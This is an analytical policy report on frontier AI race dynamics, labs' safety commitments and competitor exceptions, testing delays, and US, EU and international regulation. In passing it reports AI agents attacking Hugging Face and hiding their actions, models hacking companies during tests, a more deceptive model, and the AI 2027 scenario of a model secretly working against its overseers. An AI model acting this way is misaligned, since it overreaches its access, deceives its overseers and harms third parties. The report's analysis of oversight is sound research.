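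METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to declare the crossing, during which a lab working at double speed would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress. The estimates are uncertain enough that the delay could have resulted from an honest disagreement.

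Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, think testing and safeguards inside the labs are already inadequate. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", as Gioino reported in October. He thought missing cyber safeguards and too little adversarial testing might have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name any. The day before the briefing, Chan and Manning had published a paper on AI speeding up its own development with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and others.

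The companies have confirmed some of what Chan described. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. But testers often remove safeguards to measure a model's capabilities, so these incidents are good evidence that the tests were poorly secured but weaker evidence that labs use untested models for everyday research.

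Chan's other criticism is that published evaluations may not have reflected how the labs used their models. Managers who test a chatbot with its filters on can learn little about thousands of research agents running without filters. Incidents are also difficult to investigate afterwards. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

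### A vote on an untested researcher

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a decision about internal deployment under extreme pressure from a closing window. A model called Agent-4 does most of the AI research at a leading American company. Staff find signs that it is working against them, but no proof. After an employee leaks a memo about the problem, company leaders and government officials form an oversight committee, which has to vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese competitor about two months behind.

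The story has two endings. In one, the committee lets the work go on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and researchers return to older models and build new ones that are easier to monitor. Both endings are invented, so the story cannot show how a real committee would vote or what would happen afterwards.

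The committee's choice is difficult because Agent-4, the model under suspicion, is also the main reason for the company's lead. If the committee stops using it for two months and uses much weaker models instead, the company could lose most of that lead. If the committee keeps using it, Agent-4 will help build the next model and may also influence the tests of that model. The committee could limit the setback from stopping by keeping an older, trusted model ready to replace Agent-4, but the company would have to prepare for that before anyone had reason to suspect Agent-4.

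## Company safety commitments and their exceptions for competition

Most leading AI developers have promised in writing to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. They usually make these promises when they have a comfortable lead and testing is a small burden. The promises matter most when the lead is small, which is also when a company gains most by breaking them. States face the same commitment problem with each other, but company managers who sign these promises are trying to bind themselves or their successors.

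In the earlier worked example, the developer's temptation to skip testing grew quickly as its lead shrank. Deploying at once was worth 40 to the developer, and testing for two months first was worth 76 − 200/T, where T is its lead in months.

| Lead | Deploying at once | Testing first | Gain from breaking a promise to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 | 59 | −19 |
| 6 months | 40 | 43 | −3 |
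| 4 months | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| 3 months | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| 2 months | 40 | −24 | 64 |

A developer with a 12-month lead can sincerely promise two months of safety tests, because it would run them anyway. If its lead shrinks to three months, it will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 31, almost a third of the prize for deploying first. Customers and staff may also be more forgiving by then, because the company can blame its rival.

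Five tests help to judge whether a commitment would survive this pressure:

- Is there a clear trigger? Outsiders can check a score on a named test more easily than a manager's view that a risk is "significant".
- Does somebody independent decide whether the company has met its standard? A person who also sets launch dates has a reason to find that it has.
- Can outsiders see whether the company is complying, and can they see it before the window closes?
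- Does a breach cost the company more than it gains?
- Is there a rule for when a rival is close? Without one, managers will have to invent it under pressure.

### What the companies promised

The table compares the main promises of three developers. OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018 and later added the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has rewritten several times. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

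| Commitment | Trigger | Effect of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model reaches a High or Critical level of dangerous capability | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has such a model without comparable ones |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | A model's abilities outgrow the safety measures | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
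| Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival has passed the threshold, or soon will, without equivalent ones |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic sees a significant risk of catastrophe and believes it is leading the race | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone if rivals press ahead |
| Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Google DeepMind's use of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |

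OpenAI's Charter is the only one of these documents that commits a company to stop racing, rather than changing the rules it follows while it races. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival project that comes close to building AGI first, typically when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values, and the promise covers only careful rivals, although a careless one would put OpenAI under more pressure. By September 2026, OpenAI's president thought the company had reached AGI and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the market, but the two companies were still competing.

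The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly strict. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A rumour that a rival will launch next week or a forecast that OpenAI's lead will end in three months is not enough. Read strictly, the clause does not permit OpenAI to pre-empt a rival or cut its tests short.

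Anthropic's 2024 exception was looser, because it applied even if a rival was only about to pass the threshold. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's exception is looser still. The company presents some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they achieve little unless every relevant developer adopts them, but it does not specify how many other developers must adopt them.

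In February 2026, Anthropic revised its promise to delay, making it depend on having a lead. The company can delay without falling behind if it has a 12-month lead, but it has not promised to delay if it has none. Even a sincere commitment may therefore give no protection when a strategic window is closing. In the same revision, Anthropic undertook to publish regular risk reports, which let outsiders see more and made METR's criticism of the August report possible.

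### How the promises work in practice

Capability thresholds are the clearest triggers in these policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds them in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR thinks Anthropic may have met its threshold for faster research almost four months before the company declared that it had.

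OpenAI reached its own judgement on Astra more quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, less than four weeks after the company's first warning, that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company released it two days later. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

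By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The attack on Hugging Face was a good reason to make the rules stricter, but a company that revises its rules just as a model reaches the highest level they define could also loosen them. Outsiders cannot tell which it has done until it publishes the new text.

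In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. It did not replace the earlier framework, which OpenAI still called "the foundation" of its approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on another framework for its new training safeguards.

None of these policies gives an outsider the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who approve a launch can therefore overrule advisers who think it is unsafe. The advisers may also depend on other staff whose jobs can change. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness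 team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outsiders have recently gained more access to both companies. In September Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

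Embedded evaluators can see internal deployment, which a system card may barely mention. But they cannot stop a model, so their work protects a testing standard only if they can report to someone who will act. If a company breaks a commitment to gain a three-month lead and the evaluators' report takes four months, the company will already have benefited. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) also describes distrust of some evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and shared funding sources. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and include cool-off periods.

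A company that breaks a safety commitment mostly damages its reputation, and Amodei thinks this damage can be large. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. If he is right, a company that breaks its promises will lose researchers to its rivals.

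Labs also stand to gain a lot from moving quickly. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that both face pressure to justify those valuations by continuing to improve their models. A researcher who owns shares may also be slower to resign over a shortened test. Companies are probably most likely to keep promises to protect their reputations when a breach would be obvious and the gain from it small. A three-month lead is a large gain, and outsiders may never learn how long the tests lasted.

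### The case for competitor clauses

A careful company that stops while its rivals continue may only hand its lead to a less careful one. Anthropic made this argument when it changed its policy in February. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

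How strong the argument is depends on how dangerous the rival is. In the worked example, the leader's model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it deploys at once and an 8% chance if it tests first. With a three-month lead, two months of tests give the rival a two-thirds chance of deploying first. Suppose only the first model to be deployed can cause a catastrophe, and the rival's untested model is exactly as dangerous as the leader's. Testing then brings the overall risk to:

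1/3 × 8% + 2/3 × 20% = 16%

This is still lower than the 20% from deploying at once. Testing increases the overall risk only if the rival's model is dangerous enough:

rival's risk > 8% + 12% / (chance that the rival deploys first)

| Leader's lead | Chance that the rival deploys first | Rival's risk above which testing backfires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 20% |
| 3 months | 67% | 26% |
| 4 months | 50% | 32% |
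| 6 months | 33% | 44% |

To justify skipping safety evaluation, a company with a six-month lead would need to believe that its rival's model was more than twice as dangerous as its own untested one. The argument becomes much stronger as the lead shrinks, and with two months left it would apply to any rival more reckless than the leader. But the leader cannot judge its rival well, because it knows less about the rival's model than about its own and would benefit from concluding that the rival's is dangerous.

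OpenAI's clause relies on a slightly different argument, that safeguards achieve less once a rival has released a model without them. This is most convincing for misuse. If another company's model already gives terrorists instructions for making a pathogen, a filter on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks, though it could still stop people who cannot use the other model or who get worse answers from it.

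A rival's reckless release does not justify relaxing OpenAI's safeguards against losing control of its own model, because the release does not make that model any safer. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. A company could therefore reasonably relax a misuse filter because of a rival's release while still running every test of how its own model behaves.

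Companies with such clauses could also lower one another's standards. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the others may lower theirs to just above that level. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would not prevent this, because its safeguards could be slightly stronger than the rival's and still much weaker than they were before.

However, a promise with no exceptions might be worse. If managers think keeping it would do the company too much harm, they may break it quietly or drop it altogether. OpenAI's clause at least obliges the company to announce what it is doing. A good clause would require someone outside the company to confirm what the rival had done, name the safeguards that the company may relax, and set a date for restoring them.

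Amodei gives another reason for a careful company to stay near the front. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers, and thinks a company has more influence on the others' practices when it leads. But he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still have some of this influence.

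In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's idea of the top in safety woefully inadequate. The objection is strongest for a company deciding whether to skip a test. If a company in second place can still influence safety practices, one that loses two months of its lead keeps some of that influence, and a shortened test sets an example that other companies can copy.

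### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

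Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will achieve much less than this suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use them when pretraining begins.

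Both may be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay to Anthropic's next product could reduce its sales while hardly slowing its progress towards automated research. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue than that it will give up a strategic lead. It also came after OpenAI's two pauses, so Anthropic may have expected to lose less ground to its main rival.

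Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a false pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the delay with the training schedule from before the decision to pause.

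Anthropic also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for other work, which seems to include safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

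Several groups have estimated how such a wait would affect AI progress if a company kept to it as AI took over more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, and Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones. Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days as an industry rule.

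| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays can be longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn. They are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If all research stopped during each wait, six generations of models waiting 14 days each would lose 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. He also stresses that his figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

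The wait also shortens Anthropic's lead only slightly. By the earlier formula, if the new model would raise a lab's research speed from 1.9 to 2.2, a 14-day wait shortens its lead by about four days of a rival's progress. If the model would raise its speed to 2.9, the wait shortens the lead by 14 days, or about 15% of a three-month lead. Anthropic can probably keep a promise this small even when a rival is close.

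Anthropic's promised 14-day wait is only about half as long as the European code of practice suggests for most tests. The promise also doesn't require testing to be finished, so the company could start using a model on the fifteenth day even if its testers were still working.

The trigger includes a clear number, but its condition is vague because Anthropic itself judges whether a model "advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so it could end the wait without breaking a promise. Lifland still sees some value in the wait as practice. A lab that has used an older model for its research for two weeks will know better what it would lose by doing so for two months.

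### OpenAI's review gates

OpenAI's safety reviews require evidence rather than a fixed waiting period. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages in which the company trains and studies a model, deploys it to staff and then releases it to the public. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

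OpenAI's review before internal deployment covers a stage that policies focused on public release can miss. Once deployed internally, a model leaves its sandbox and gains access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easily people can monitor it. Testers also replay records of real programming work to see how the model behaves on ordinary tasks.

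The gates have clear triggers, because a model either has access to the company's systems or does not. Oversight is weaker, because the Safety Advisory Group that may examine decisions at each stage and the board committee that oversees those decisions are both part of OpenAI. Managers in a hurry could keep every gate but require less evidence to pass it.

A model can also do valuable work before it reaches the first gate. OpenAI lets researchers use models inside the sandbox before they finish safety training. 日本時事新聞 gives the example of 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At this stage the company relies on isolation and monitoring, which should prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But isolation does not stop staff from acting on flawed results or using an unreviewed model's ideas to design its successor.

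OpenAI has begun to address this in its training guidelines. It wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and hopes eventually to produce full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It calls these an "aspirational north star" because AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

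### Reserving part of a lead in advance

A company could also decide how much of its lead to use for testing, before it knows what the new model can do or how close its rivals are. Managers who expect a six-month lead might set aside two months for tests and plan the launch around the remaining four. They would then treat testing, like training, as part of building the model.

A company should reserve a fixed minimum amount of time for safety tests, because a share of its lead shrinks just when the company is under most pressure. A company that reserves a third of its lead gets two months if the lead is six months but only one if the lead falls to three, even though the tests take just as long. It could instead guarantee the time its testers say they need and add more when its lead is long.

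Managers can make the time reserved for testing harder to cut. They can promise customers a model some weeks after the tests end instead of on a fixed date. Before training ends, they can also tell evaluators and the board how much time is reserved, so the board will know at once if managers later cut it.

Preparing the tests early makes the reserve cheaper. In the worked example, a leader needs a lead of 5.6 months before two months of testing is worthwhile. If it does half the work while the model is still in training, only one month remains. The chance of losing first place falls from 2/T to 1/T, and testing first is worth:

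76 − 100/T

This exceeds 40 if the lead is longer than about 2.8 months, so halving the delay also halves the lead the company needs. Apollo could not assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it had to develop new experiments. Some of that work might have been possible earlier, but the final model would still need testing.

A drawback of making the reserve public is that rivals learn how long they have to catch up. But a rival that can see the leader keeping its reserve may also have less reason to cut its own tests. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so.

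Lifland would go much further and pause AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, using nearly the whole American lead for safety. This plan depends heavily on a good estimate of the lead. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. A two-month reserve is enough time to test one model properly, but not to do the research needed to fix any problems found.

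Even if the United States could reserve two months for safety evaluation without losing its lead over other countries, that might seem too long to an American company with a domestic rival six weeks behind. The company would lose much less if its rival also reserved two months, but antitrust law makes companies wary of promising that to each other.

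## Laws, verification and shared rewards

A government can hold every competing company to the same rule, something the companies cannot safely promise each other. In the worked example, if both developers must test for two months, the rival is delayed as much as the leader, so the leader still launches first. Even with a lead of only two weeks, it gets 76 instead of 40.

The temptation then passes to the follower. A developer that is two weeks behind can skip its tests and deploy while the leader is still running its own. It gets 40 for coming first with an untested model. If it obeys the rule and comes second, it gets only:

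0.92 × 20 − 0.08 × 200 = 2.4

To deter the follower, the penalty for breaking the rule would therefore have to exceed 37.6, over a third of the prize for first place. A follower that is a year behind cannot overtake by breaking the rule, so the rule is much easier to enforce when the lead is long.

Outside measures can change four parts of this calculation:

- A testing standard that binds all close rivals reduces what the leader gains by skipping tests.
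- Fines and forfeited deposits raise the penalty.
- Shared profits, or better preparation for coming second, raise the value of second place.
- Monitoring and audits improve what each developer knows about its rivals.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, which is already in force, places its heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

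Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that neither state's law requires a company to run any particular test, which leaves the necessary level of testing unclear. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as an important addition.

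| Law or policy | Status | Testing or disclosure | Internal deployment | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow one's own framework | Covered by the framework and by confidential summaries to the state | Excludes lawful federal activity |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Same exclusion |
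| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus yearly audits of compliance | Closely follows California | Same exclusion |
| EU AI Act | Phasing in through 2027 | Testing of high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models | Mainly covers models on the EU market | Excludes purely military systems |
| US federal policy | No general law on frontier models | Neither | No general rule | The Pentagon sets its own rules |

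SB 53 defines deployment as giving a model to third parties, so a lab can use a model internally without publishing a report on it. But the lab's framework must explain how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. The lab must also send summaries of these assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, so a three-month lead could begin and end between two summaries.

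The states require companies to follow their own frameworks, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. This also makes the exceptions in those frameworks lawful, so a company that correctly uses its competitor clause is still complying. A company can also rewrite its framework, and California gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The fines are small, with California's capped at $1 million per violation. In the worked example, a developer with a three-month lead gains 31% of the first prize by skipping its tests, so a single $1 million fine would deter it only if the prize were worth less than about $3.2 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the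 computing power cost $25 billion, the first fine could reach $2.5 billion and deter a developer competing for a prize of up to about $8 billion.

New York can fine repeat offenders $3 million, and its attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. An order to stop using a model would hurt a company rushing to use its lead far more than the fine would, provided the court acted before the company lost that lead.

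Staff may be able to raise the alarm sooner. California protects employees who tell the attorney general about a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices colleagues using an untested model may not be protected. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

The EU AI Act's requirements include adversarial evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk and assessments of high-risk systems before sale (Qi, 2026). Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* treats the Act as a minimum quality standard. This overstates the Act's demands on general-purpose models, because a company can carry out an evaluation without having to reach a particular score. Europe's standards bodies have also repeatedly fallen behind in writing the technical standards, and a company can launch earlier outside the EU.

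The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. It also reports that no rule sets a substantive standard that frontier models must meet before release.

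Federal officials currently intervene case by case, as they did when they had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Two drafts in Congress would change this. A bipartisan House proposal from June would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also require audits of the leading labs twice a year (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft from September would go further and let the government block unsafe models, and it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

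Military use is the largest gap. All three state laws exclude lawful federal activity, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Only Congress could write a testing rule that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive.

### Quality standards and compulsory delays

A legislature that wants more testing can require an AI model to pass tests before release, or it can require the company to wait. Qi compares the two rules by modeling two companies whose AI becomes better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release takes 70% of the market. Without regulation, both release after 0.38 units of time, although society would benefit most from release at 2.64.

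Suppose the government then makes each company wait between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement because the regulator has to review a fixed version, as it would with a new drug. The company that announces first also releases first, so both companies announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. They release on the same day as before, but their models are less developed.

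Qi's formulas give the following results for a wait of 0.19, half the unregulated development time. Quality and harm both run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Development time | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Wait, with development frozen | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Wait, with development continuing | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Best quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The same delay does harm or good depending on whether the company is allowed to keep working during it. Qi accepts this and adds that a delay may also be harmless if competition is weak.

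A regulator has good reason to bar changes to a model during testing, since testers may have to start again after each one. But the ban shouldn't stop a company from repairing a fault the testers have just found, so a better rule would allow repairs and require testers to repeat the affected tests. To discourage companies from submitting half-finished models, the regulator could refuse to start the review period until a model has passed some basic checks.

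Quality standards do well in Qi's model partly because a more developed system is always safer in that model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which is more capable but more deceptive, is a counterexample. A useful standard would have to measure safety directly. If nobody can define the pass mark, as Qi concedes, the standard may become a delay of unknown length.

When a rival is close, one advantage of a fixed waiting period is that anyone can check whether 60 days have passed, while managers and testers can argue for weeks about whether a test result is good enough. A law could require both a minimum testing period and a standard that the model must meet at the end of it.

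Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment. Qi thinks this delay could cause the same problem as the frozen wait, but offers no evidence on whether it has led Chinese companies to submit worse models.

### Deposits and shared prizes

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy AGI. A developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit, whether or not anything goes wrong. A fine imposed only after a disaster would be useless if nobody survived to collect it.

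Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice what each developer would lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where that loss was 200 and AGI had a 50% chance of being safe, a deposit of 400 raises the pre-emption threshold from 20 to the social threshold of 420.

Tan's formula does not quite match the proposal, because it takes the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the developer loses the money for any uncertified deployment, half as much is enough:

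(10 + 200) / 0.5 = 420

Even the smaller sum is unrealistic for a global catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post twice the catastrophe's cost, and regards the rule as a practical target only for disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits still help. In the worked example, a deposit only has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping its tests, which is 37.6 for the follower two weeks behind. The developer gets its money back if it tests the model and obtains the certificate.

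The certificate then becomes the weak point. A company with billions of dollars at stake would press the certifier to work quickly, and the certifier would need to see the model and how the company was using it. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals permanently might also consider the deposit a reasonable price. Tan makes the same objection and therefore wants to share the prize as well.

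For a winner-takes-all race, the share that second place must receive is:

expected catastrophe loss / (investment + 2 × expected catastrophe loss)

With an investment of 10 and an expected loss of 100, this gives the 48% mentioned earlier. If the expected loss were 10, the share would be 33%. The share rises with the danger but stays below half. A fixed percentage could therefore be too low if the technology proved more dangerous than the negotiators expected.

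Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AGI after someone has earned them. However, nobody can force the winner to pay if it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The clause is enforceable only if courts and other states still have power over the winner, which would mean its advantage is smaller than the racers feared. The clause is more credible between two companies in one country than between two governments, and it could share revenue much more easily than military power.

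Second place can also become more valuable without a treaty. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the benefits of advanced AI will arrive over years and that accidents will reduce them. A country that adopts AI later but manages the accidents better could benefit more overall.

Suppose the first country earns 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while the second starts a year later, earns the same amount and loses only 20. After four years each has gained 240, and after that the second country is ahead. These figures are only illustrative, and the argument fails if the first country can keep the second from using the technology. It also gives a company less reason to be patient than a government, because a company may not survive four years in second place.

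### What monitoring and audits can show

Many of these measures depend on knowing what a rival is doing. Inspectors who monitor computing power can estimate the earliest date a developer could finish training a new model. Suppose a rival runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of their capacity. It would need about 290 days to carry out 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. With 100,000 chips, it would need about 29 days.

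If inspectors can rule out the larger cluster, the leader knows it has time for two months of tests. That estimate is wrong if the rival has hidden chips, steals the leader's model or finds a way to train with fewer operations. Chip monitoring also can't show whether anyone has tested the finished model.

Auditors with access to a company's records can check which version the testers received, how long they had it and when staff began using it. A yearly audit, as in Illinois, may come too late, but evaluators embedded in the company could object while the tests are still running.

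California is slowly moving towards stronger audits. According to Moses, one new law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, with the approval criteria due in May 2027, and another sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification and embedded auditors. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so the state can rarely respond to a three-month lead once it appears.

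Better information can also cause a rush. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both developers are far from AGI, because each can see that the other is not about to deploy. Near the end, a follower may learn from the same monitoring that the leader has almost finished, and may then deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger when closely matched teams knew each other's capabilities.

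Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting on a company's conduct while keeping its progress confidential. For example, they could certify that the company has not started using its new model before finishing the tests, which would reassure a rival without revealing the model's scores. Publishing news about progress only when it is reassuring would not work, because rivals would soon learn to treat silence as a warning.

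Even perfect reports on rivals' conduct would do little to reassure a developer with a preventive motive, because it could still lose ground to a rival that follows every rule. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

### Agreements between countries and companies

A national testing rule protects an American lab's position against other American labs, but a Chinese lab could still overtake them. The United States and China have reached one narrow agreement on military AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to limit its role in nuclear decisions, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

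An agreement on testing would be harder to reach. Each government can benefit from keeping AI out of nuclear decisions even if the other cheats, because doing so lowers the risk that its own weapons will be used by mistake. But a government that tests its models while the other does not may lose its lead. Both would also have to give inspectors access to some of their most closely guarded companies.

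The most ambitious proposals, such as Lifland's, would slow AI development in both the United States and China. A more modest agreement could require equal testing time for each new model without slowing development. If both sides complied, the United States would keep roughly its current lead. The two governments could also renew the agreement model by model, which would limit what either lost if the other broke it once. China's existing review before deployment offers a starting point, though American officials would want evidence they could check themselves.

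International politics has moved away from AI safety. Kraus notes that the Group of Seven's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that international meetings have turned towards investment and adoption, although recent advances are reviving interest in the risks. Kraus warns that leaders who put off cooperation may later have to act under intense time pressure, without the trust or institutions they need. The warning applies to a closing window, since negotiators could hardly build an inspection system during a three-month lead.

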